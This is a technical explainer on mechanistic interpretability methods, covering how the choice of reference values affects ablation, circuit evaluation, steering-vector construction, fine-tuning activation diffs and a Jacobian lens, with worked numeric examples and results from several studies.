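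A counterfactual replacement takes its activations from a second prompt. In the indirect-object task, the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The second prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so substituting its activations removes the information about which name was repeated and keeps the rest. Someone has to design such pairs for every task, and many behaviours have no obvious pair. The replacement also depends on the current prompt, so it can leak useful information about that prompt. Li and Janson call this partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement is independent of the prompt.

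### States the model never reaches

Suppose a component is +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, and later layers square it, so the output is 9 on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the component with its mean of 0, a value it never takes, and the output drops to 0. This suggests a large effect even though the component's variation made no difference to the output. Resampling always inserts +3 or −3, so the output stays at 9.

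Resampling does worse when components' values have to match. Suppose the later layers multiply the component by a second one that always has the same value, so the output is again 9 on every prompt. Resampling only the first component gives it the wrong sign half of the time. The later layers then multiply +3 by −3, which are both ordinary values but never occur together in the unmodified model, and the output becomes −9, an error of 18. Mean ablation gives an output of 0, an error of 9.

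Li and Janson argue that almost any replacement inside a network creates a combination of activations that the model would not produce by itself, because the activations are nearly functions of one another. They therefore consider it more useful to ask whether the combination gives the later layers false information than whether it is unusual.

In the simplest case, we can calculate the cost of using another prompt's value instead of the mean. Let the output equal the component's value, with variance σ² across prompts, and measure the squared error. Replacing the value with the average over n other prompts from the same distribution gives an expected error of

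σ²(1 + 1/n).

The first term comes from the current prompt's distance from the true mean, and the second from the error in estimating that mean. Resampling is the case n = 1, so its expected error is twice the error from using the exact mean.

### The constant that does least damage

Optimal ablation chooses a constant by minimising the damage directly:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

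where M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss, such as the KL divergence. Li and Janson start from the component's mean over task prompts and adjust a by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant on the same prompts. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The best constant is the mean when the loss is the squared error and the later computation is linear in the component, with coefficients independent of the component's value. In the squaring example, the best constant is +3 or −3, and either gives zero loss.

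Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
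|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, most of the loss from zero, mean or resample ablation could therefore have been avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. The resampling and mean figures differ by a factor of about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 in the linear calculation.

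Optimal ablation minimises loss by design, so its low loss alone doesn't show that it measures importance best. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, although it comes from one task on which the counterfactual pairs work well. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The constant is optimal only for the prompts used to fit it, so optimal ablation still depends on a reference distribution.

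### Which prompts and positions go into the mean

A mean over task prompts preserves whatever those prompts share, which can include the behaviour under study. Suppose a component outputs 4 whenever a name appears twice and 0 otherwise. Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so the task mean is 4 and replacing the component with it has no effect. The original study of the task instead averaged over corrupted prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts don't repeat a name, so the mean is 0 and replacing the component with it reveals the component's role.

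Both sets of prompts still call for a name as the next word, so replacing an activation with either set's mean leaves the constant signal for a name in place. A mean over general text would remove most of that signal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a mean over pretraining text. The paper acknowledges objections to mean ablation, including that it can put the model in an unfamiliar state and that it removes variation the model may depend on. But it notes that mean ablation gives a much more complete account of a mechanism than substituting activations from another prompt, which leaves in place the parts of the mechanism that both prompts use.

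The researcher must also decide whether to average each token position separately. If a component outputs 1, 2 and 3 at the first three positions of every prompt, averaging by position gives 1, 2 and 3 again, and the ablation has no effect. A single mean over all positions is 2 everywhere, which removes the positional information. Averaging by position works best when the same kind of word appears at the same position in every prompt. If a name is the second word in some prompts and the fourth in others, the mean at either position mixes activations from names with activations from other words.

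Prompts of different lengths cause a further problem. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 indirect-object prompts, but only the longest ones reach the last positions. If a single prompt is longest, the mean at its final position is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

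The number of prompts matters too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published account of the indirect-object mechanism scored higher when they averaged over a larger number of corrupted prompts. The linear calculation suggests that this happens because a noisy mean adds to the error from the ablation itself. The original study used about seven prompts per sentence template. In that calculation, averaging over seven prompts would add 14% to the squared error, and averaging over a hundred would add 1%. This sampling error shifts the expected score in one direction instead of scattering scores evenly around the right value.

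### The right circuit depends on the replacement

Much ablation research looks for circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit preserves the output, a property they call faithfulness. The replacement value then affects hundreds or thousands of connections at once.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a compiled transformer, whose algorithm is known because its weights come from a written program instead of training. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, provides only token positions. These are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact, and the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys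 them.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had earlier used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for three search methods based on resampling, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score individual connections, then compared all three with the resampling circuit. Each method recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation. For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to study only how the model selects the right name.

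Li and Janson found that the replacement also affects how well a circuit appears to perform. They searched for circuits on the indirect-object task and on the greater-than task, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. On the indirect-object task, the 1,000-connection circuits they found under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those found under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

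The choice of replacement also changed how circuits worked out by hand compared with the best alternatives. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below the manual one for indirect objects and 42% below it for greater-than. Under the other replacements, circuits smaller than the manual ones had losses 84–85% and 70–84% lower, respectively. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits are probably close to correct and that spoofing had made them look poor. But optimal ablation also fits a constant for each component, which might compensate for real gaps in a circuit.

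### Benchmarks that vary the reference

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with counterfactual, mean and optimal-constant replacements. All three used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. The score measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, and 0 is the best score. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the counterfactual circuits scored 0.03, the mean circuits 0.29, the optimal-constant circuits 0.30 and random circuits 0.75. Counterfactual replacement also scored best in the benchmark's other comparisons on language models.

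However, the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual replacements, and *MIB* attributes part of their advantage to this match between search and test. A separate test supports that explanation, although it covers only one small model. Because that model's circuit is known, *MIB* could measure how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, without using counterfactual replacements in the test. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the mean scored 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and the counterfactual 0.73.

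Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, kept the circuits fixed and varied only the replacement used to score them. They made competing circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of published ones. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then tested how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 others. The table shows, for four tasks in trained language models, how often the circuit with the better score did worse on the test.

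| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The behavioural test always used resampling, which gives resampling an advantage in the table. That advantage can't explain why zero did much worse than the mean on the greater-than task but better on the indirect-object task. The indirect-object difference was larger when Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit with its altered versions, with the mean leading to the wrong choice in 33.9% of pairs and zero in 3.9%. Whether zero or the mean is safer therefore depends on the task.

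They attribute many of these errors to context distortion, in which the components inside a circuit receive unfamiliar inputs because everything outside it has changed. To test this, they restored some of the replaced signals to their original values in 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. These included 49 of the 50 pairs scored with resampling, so using activations from real prompts had not prevented the distortion. Because the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, this result doesn't show how often a typical restoration works.

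The replacement also affects which of the model's answers a circuit appears to explain. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the indirect-object prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the published circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. The figures were 91.2% and 40.6% with resampling, and about 100% and 10.0% with optimal ablation. A circuit can therefore look excellent under a constant replacement because the constant removes the influences that cause the model's errors.

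The higher error agreement under resampling doesn't necessarily make it the better test, because with only two candidate names, random disturbance will sometimes produce the model's wrong answer by chance. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted combinations of attention head and position to the circuit, its agreement on errors rose to 75.1% under mean ablation and 60.9% under resampling. The missing influences were real, and once the circuit included them, the noise from resampling seems to have lowered agreement.

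### Conclusions that survive a change of replacement

Some results hardly depend on the reference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

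The main experiments used zero ablation. Components recurred across examples, but removing a task's circuit hurt accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Few neurons recurred, but removing them hurt their own task much more than other tasks.

Li and Subramani then repeated the ablations, replacing each activation with its mean at the same token position over corrupted versions of the target task's prompts. In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of random units of the same kinds, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy lost, in percentage points, by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

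| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between components and neurons held under both replacements. Accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for components with either method, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Some finer results changed. The necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36 for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the specificity gap of the RelP component circuits rose from −1.0 to 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B.

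Li and Subramani ablated the same circuits both times, so they checked the measurement of a circuit but not the search for one. The ablations were also large. The EAP-IG component circuits in the Gemma models contained roughly 20 or more of the 26 MLP blocks, and removing that much of a network may ruin its answers whatever replaces the activations. The neuron results are more persuasive because those circuits are a much smaller fraction of the model.

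Two studies of narrower mechanisms also found that different replacements gave similar results. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the model is given sums whose answers are all one too high and has to continue the pattern. Ablating the attention heads responsible for adding one made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a value specific to each prompt, or a mean over 100 ordinary addition prompts. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the first MLP block ranked highest under zero, mean and swapped activations. Large effects like these will probably persist when the reference changes, but small differences between circuits are less likely to.

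### Removing a single direction

Researchers can also ablate one direction in the residual stream and leave the rest of the vector alone. Let u be a vector of length 1 along that direction, so that h·u is the hidden state's coordinate along it. Projecting the direction to zero gives

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

To set the coordinate to a reference mean instead, the researcher adds back the coordinate of the mean hidden state μ:

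h′ = h − (h·u)u + (μ·u)u.

Suppose the mean hidden state is (4, 1) on prompts without some concept and (6, 1) on prompts with it, so u = (1, 0). The first formula changes a hidden state of (7, 3) to (0, 3). The second, with the concept-free prompts as the reference, changes it to (4, 3). Each edit sets the first coordinate to one value for all prompts, so both remove the same information. Their results differ only by the constant vector (4, 0), just as zero and mean ablation of a whole component differ by a constant.

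That constant matters because zero is 4 units below the concept-free group, twice the distance between the two groups. A concept-free prompt at (4, 3) needs no correction, and the second formula leaves it unchanged, but the first moves it to (0, 3). If the next layer rescales vectors to length 1, as many transformers roughly do, (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 3) becomes (0, 1). The projection was meant to change only the first coordinate, but after rescaling it has also changed the second. The two formulas give the same result only when the reference mean is zero along u.

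*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) generalises the second formula in a method called affine concept editing. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The method first moves the coordinate to the concept-free mean and then adds α times the difference between the two group means. The result is the concept-free mean when α = 0 and the mean of the prompts with the concept when α = 1. In the example, the coordinate becomes 4 + 2α, so projecting to zero is equivalent to setting α = −2, far outside the range of 0 to 1 between the group means.

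The reference set determines where α = 0 lies. If half of its prompts contain the concept and half don't, the reference coordinate is 5 and the edit puts every prompt halfway between the two groups. If 90% of its prompts are concept-free, the reference coordinate is 4.2.

*Representation Surgery* (2024) treats affine edits more generally, using the mean and covariance of the hidden states for each value of a concept. It distinguishes functions that conceal the concept from those that steer towards a chosen value. The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector to every hidden state. Adding (−2, 0) would change first coordinates of 7 and 5 to 5 and 3, shifting the prompts towards the concept-free group but preserving the differences between them.

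## Choosing the prompts behind a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between the means of two reference sets, one of prompts that show the behaviour and one of prompts that don't. Anything that differs on average between the sets enters the vector, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

### From paired prompts to a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, describe the standard procedure:

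1. Write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite.
2. Make two prompts from each question, one ending in the letter of the behaviour's answer (the positive prompt) and one ending in the other letter (the negative prompt).
3. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
4. Subtract the mean over the negative prompts from the mean over the positive prompts. The result is the steering vector v.
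5. While the model writes a reply, add αv to the residual stream at that layer, at every position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every one with α = 1 and α = −1 on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effects. In the 13-billion version, adding the vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's goals, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the vector for sycophancy slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger values of α made free-text replies worse.

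### Everything that differs on average

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for the behaviour and one for a format such as bulleted lists. The positive prompts have mean (3, 1) and the negative prompts have mean (1, 1), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0), which changes only the behaviour coordinate, as intended.

Now suppose every positive prompt also uses the format, which adds (0, 2) to its hidden state. The positive mean becomes (3, 3) and the vector becomes (2, 2). Its cosine with the intended vector is 4/(2 × 2.83), or 0.71. Steering with this vector pushes the model towards bulleted lists as strongly as towards the behaviour, and lowering α weakens both pushes equally. If the researcher rescales the vector to its intended length of 2, it becomes (1.41, 1.41), so the push towards the behaviour falls by 29%, from 2 to 1.41.

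This is reference mismatch, so adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. The error depends on how much more common the format is in one set than in the other. If a share p of the positive prompts and a share q of the negative prompts use it, the format coordinate of the vector is 2(p − q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0, the vector is (2, 1) and its cosine with the intended vector is 0.89. With p = q, the format cancels however common it is, so a researcher can balance a confound across the two sets instead of removing it.

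The answer letters in contrastive activation addition are a confound of this kind. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, and also separate by behaviour from about a third of the way through the layers. If the answer that matches the behaviour is A in 70% of the questions, the positive set has 70% As and the negative set has 30%, so 40% of the difference between the two letters stays in the vector.

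### A label and a format that took over

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how badly an unbalanced label can mislead. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the main dataset. To correct this, they built a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean activation on successes. But on contradiction problems, success almost always coincided with the label "contradiction" and failure with "entailment", so the two sets differed in their labels as well as in the quality of the reasoning.

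Adding the vector only on contradiction problems raised accuracy to 100%. Adding it on entailment problems lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector made the model prefer one answer word, and it called many of these problems contradictions too. Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead of a difference in means gave a similar drop, to 44.2%, so the fault lies in the prompt sets rather than in the averaging.

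Yuan and Vlachos suggest either balancing the successes and failures within each label, so that p = q, or removing the vector's component along the labels' unembedding directions. They also recommend testing a vector on problems that the model already solves and that use the same labels. Unrelated tests such as trivia can't reveal this bias, because "contradiction" is never a plausible answer to them.

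Prompt format can dominate a vector in the same way. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving antonyms. To build one, they took the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on the task, averaged each head's output over 50 prompts, and summed the averages. They did not subtract an average over a second set of prompts, so nothing cancelled the effect of the format. For the same task, the vector built from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to the one built from multiple-choice prompts.

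In one test, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, from antonym vectors built from different prompts.

| Prompts behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
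| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vectors come from different attention heads than the function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues selected these heads because their outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. Concept vectors carried over better to new formats, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. Choosing which components to average can therefore offset some of the bias in the prompts, but it can also weaken the steering effect.

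### Matched pairs, separate sets and free text

For a given two sets of prompts, how they are paired doesn't affect the vector, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Pairing is useful because it ensures that both sets contain the same questions, so topic, length and wording cancel. With separate sets, these cancel only if the researcher has balanced them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automates the construction of contrasting prompts, warns that positive and negative sets often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing.

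The steering vector also depends on which negative examples the behaviour is compared with. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows negative examples that are either the opposite of the concept or unrelated to it, and these can give different directions. For example, if the second coordinate represents whether the text gives an opinion, flattering replies might have mean (1, 1), harsh replies (−1, 1) and ordinary factual text (0, 0). Flattering minus harsh is then (2, 0), while flattering minus factual is (1, 1). The second vector would also make the model more opinionated, because factual text, unlike harsh replies, gives no opinion.

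Multiple-choice prompts make matching easy, since a single letter at a known position expresses the behaviour. Their drawback is that users mostly want free text. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from multiple-choice questions also shifted free-text replies, as rated by GPT-4, so they had captured more than a preference for letters. A researcher who builds the vector from free text instead has to decide which positions to average, because the behaviour may appear in only part of a passage.

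### Subtracting the mean of general text

Some behaviours have no natural opposite. A researcher who wants fantasy stories can collect examples of fantasy, but what is the negative set? Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, use a sample of general training text. They write each hidden state in the target set as

hᵢ = aᵢf + b + eᵢ,

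where f is the direction they want, aᵢ is its strength in example i, b is an offset that all of the model's activations share, and eᵢ is everything else. If the eᵢ average out to zero, the mean over the target set is āf + b, where ā is the average strength. The mean over general text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves āf.

The offset can be much larger than the part specific to each topic. Let the offset be b = (10, 10), and let fantasy add (2, 0) and sport add (0, 2). The uncentred means are (12, 10) and (10, 12), which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. After centring, they are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.

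Jorgensen and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 XL. They compared the mean hidden states for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories with the model's word directions. Without centring, the five closest words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy words included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports words included "victorious" and "triumph". Centring also improved simple function vectors for GPT-J, raising average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of that gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't seem to predict which layers would benefit, so the shared offset may not be the whole explanation.

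Taking the difference between the means of two matched sets removes b, because both means contain it. Subtracting the mean over general text is a weaker control because it removes only what the target prompts share with ordinary text. Fantasy stories differ from web pages both in being stories and in being fantasy, so the centred vector contains some of both. Subtracting the mean over stories in other genres instead would remove the story form.

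Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this narrower kind of reference. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for each emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the mean across emotions, which largely cancels the effects of the story form and the topics.

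Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected readings along these vectors. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variance, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. This made the readings less noisy without changing the qualitative findings. They still expect the vectors to contain some confounds.

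### Seven ways to prompt for the same behaviour

How much does the wording around a question matter if the questions themselves stay the same? Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. They varied three things:

- whether the prompt already ends with an answer, as in the procedure of Panickssery and colleagues
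- whether it opens with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour
- whether it opens with five worked examples of the behaviour or its opposite.

Three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations. The combination with none of these elements is excluded because its positive and negative prompts would be identical, so seven prompt types remain. For each type and dataset, Braun and colleagues built a vector at layer 13 from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 other samples. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour and the logit of the other answer.

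All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved 29–43% of the test samples in the wrong direction, depending on the type. This share varied more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, some prompt types had a negative average effect.

The vectors differed much more than their average effects did. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The highest values, from 0.61 upwards, were among the three types that combined a given answer with an instruction, examples or both. The types without a given answer had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Braun and colleagues point out that the model is choosing an answer when the prompt doesn't give one, but preparing the token after the answer when it does.

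Nearly orthogonal vectors can work equally well because the test measures only one number. Adding a small vector v changes that number by approximately g·v, where g is the number's gradient. If g = (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise it by about 2, although their cosine is 0. Equal scores therefore don't show that two vectors represent the same thing or rule out a confound in either.

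In a longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) adds that vectors built from different prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The correlations were much weaker on individual questions, and sometimes negative, so the prompt type still affects which questions a vector helps with.

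Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour and that better training prompts probably can't fix it. The evidence supports this for changes in wrapping, but Braun used the same questions in every prompt type and didn't introduce an imbalance like the one Yuan and Vlachos found. The experiment also used one model and one multiple-choice test format, and Braun acknowledges that the format may have favoured vectors built from prompts in the same format.

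### Agreement among the training differences

Both studies looked for signs, before any steering, that a vector would work. The main sign is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences it averages. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

Two examples show what agreement measures. If one pair of prompts gives the difference (2, 1) and another gives (2, −1), their mean is (2, 0) and the agreement is 0.89. If the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), their lengths are the same as before, but the mean shrinks to (1, 0) and the agreement falls to 0.45. Most of each difference has cancelled, so the steering vector describes neither pair well.

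Braun's follow-up measured this cancellation by dividing the length of the individual differences by the length of the vector. The ratio averaged about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio is one divided by the agreement, so these values correspond to agreements of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. Even for the easiest behaviours, the vectors were only moderately aligned with the differences that produced them. Shuffling the pairs changes the individual differences and therefore the ratio, but it doesn't change the vector.

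Steering was also less reliable when the two sets of activations overlapped along the line through their means. Braun measured their separation by projecting the activations onto that line and dividing the distance between the means by the typical spread within each set. Linear classifiers could fully separate the sets even for behaviours that steered poorly, but this is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation in this model has 4,096 entries, and with more entries than examples a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

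Agreement is a less useful guide for choosing between prompt types. Prompts with instructions or examples gave higher agreement than prompts with only a given answer, but they didn't steer better overall. The format example suggests why. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 3, 0) and (2, −3, 0), where the first coordinate is the behaviour. Their mean is (2, 0, 0) and the agreement is 0.55. If an instruction in front of every positive prompt adds (0, 0, 6) to each difference, the mean becomes (2, 0, 6) and the agreement rises to 0.90, but the cosine with the intended vector falls from 1 to 0.32. So although low agreement is a warning, high agreement shows only that the pairs have something in common, which may be a confound.

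### A shift that appears on unrelated text

The two means can also come from the same prompts and two different models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They ran both versions on 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and calculated

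δⱼ = E[h_tuned,ⱼ(x) − h_original,ⱼ(x)]

at each of the first five token positions j, in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning.

The averages revealed that subject anyway. Minder and colleagues converted each δ into a list of related tokens and also used δ as a steering vector. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model that had learned false facts about baking began a document on a cake-baking method. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the subject.

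They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. With up to five test prompts of its own, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences identified it for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

The difference on text x can be written as c + r(x), where c is a shift common to all texts and r(x) depends on the text. If fine-tuning changed only the activations on baking texts, by 10 units, and one web text in a thousand were about baking, the average difference would be 0.01, compared with 1 if every text shifted by 1 unit. A clearly readable average therefore suggests that c is large. The measurements are also taken at the first few tokens, which supports this because the model has seen too little text by then to identify the topic.

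The choice of reference texts hardly affects c, which any collection would include, but it strongly affects r(x). A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would almost vanish from an average over ordinary web text, so a clean result from this method doesn't rule out other effects of fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the common shift was a kind of overfitting. When every training document concerns one subject, the model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's value and left the rest unchanged. Prediction error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On general text, error fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been hurting their predictions there. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, but replacing the activation along other directions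 had a similar effect.

### Mixing unrelated data into the training

If the shift comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 fine-tuning documents with 4,000 to 80,000 general web texts (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2). Even the smallest amount of web text made the traces much weaker. At 1:1, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. At 1:2, steering with δ produced text about as similar to the fine-tuning data as ordinary replies were.

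A likely explanation is that a bias towards baking now raises the error on the general texts, so the model has lower error if it uses what it learned only where that is relevant. In the terms above, mixing moves the change from c into r(x). Mixing can also weaken the learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at 1:0.1, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline was considerably smaller in the other two models.

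The outputs on unrelated text can still reveal the subject even when the average difference no longer does. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026), a follow-up co-written by Minder, compared the two models' logits. It listed the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position in a reference corpus, then counted how often each token was listed. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio up to 1:2. Counting can pick up a token whose logit rises slightly in many places, even if the token is never likely enough for the model to output it.

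The corpus used for the counts also matters. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary web text was enough for most of the models they studied, but a multilingual corpus revealed additional behaviours in models that responded differently depending on the language of the question. Those behaviours are part of r(x), so the reference texts have to include contexts that elicit them.

The method used to interpret an activation difference can also hide the subject of the fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates these differences into sentences and reports that the sentences tend to emphasize the format of the text over the subject of the fine-tuning. This may partly explain why the method did worse than Minder and colleagues' method on models fine-tuned to misbehave.

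*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead multiplies the average difference by an averaged Jacobian of the original model. This estimates how the shift would change the final layer, which determines the model's next word, without assuming that the middle layer represents words the same way the final layer does. The reading then depends on both the text used to compute the difference and the text used to average the Jacobian.

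## Fitting an averaged Jacobian to read and steer a model

The Jacobian lens uses one general set of prompts to find a direction for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a researcher building a steering vector has to choose prompts for each behaviour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. When applied to a hidden state, the lens lists the words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say next or later in the text.

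### From local slopes to a list of words

On a single prompt, the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t has a separate local Jacobian for each target position t′ that it can affect. The lens matrix is the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over source positions t, target positions t′ from t onwards, and prompts. Each layer gets one matrix. To read a hidden state h from a new prompt, the researcher computes

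lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. The matrix takes the place of all layers after ℓ, and the model's usual output steps turn the result into a score for each token. The row of W_U J_ℓ for a given token is that token's lens vector, v. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product h·v.

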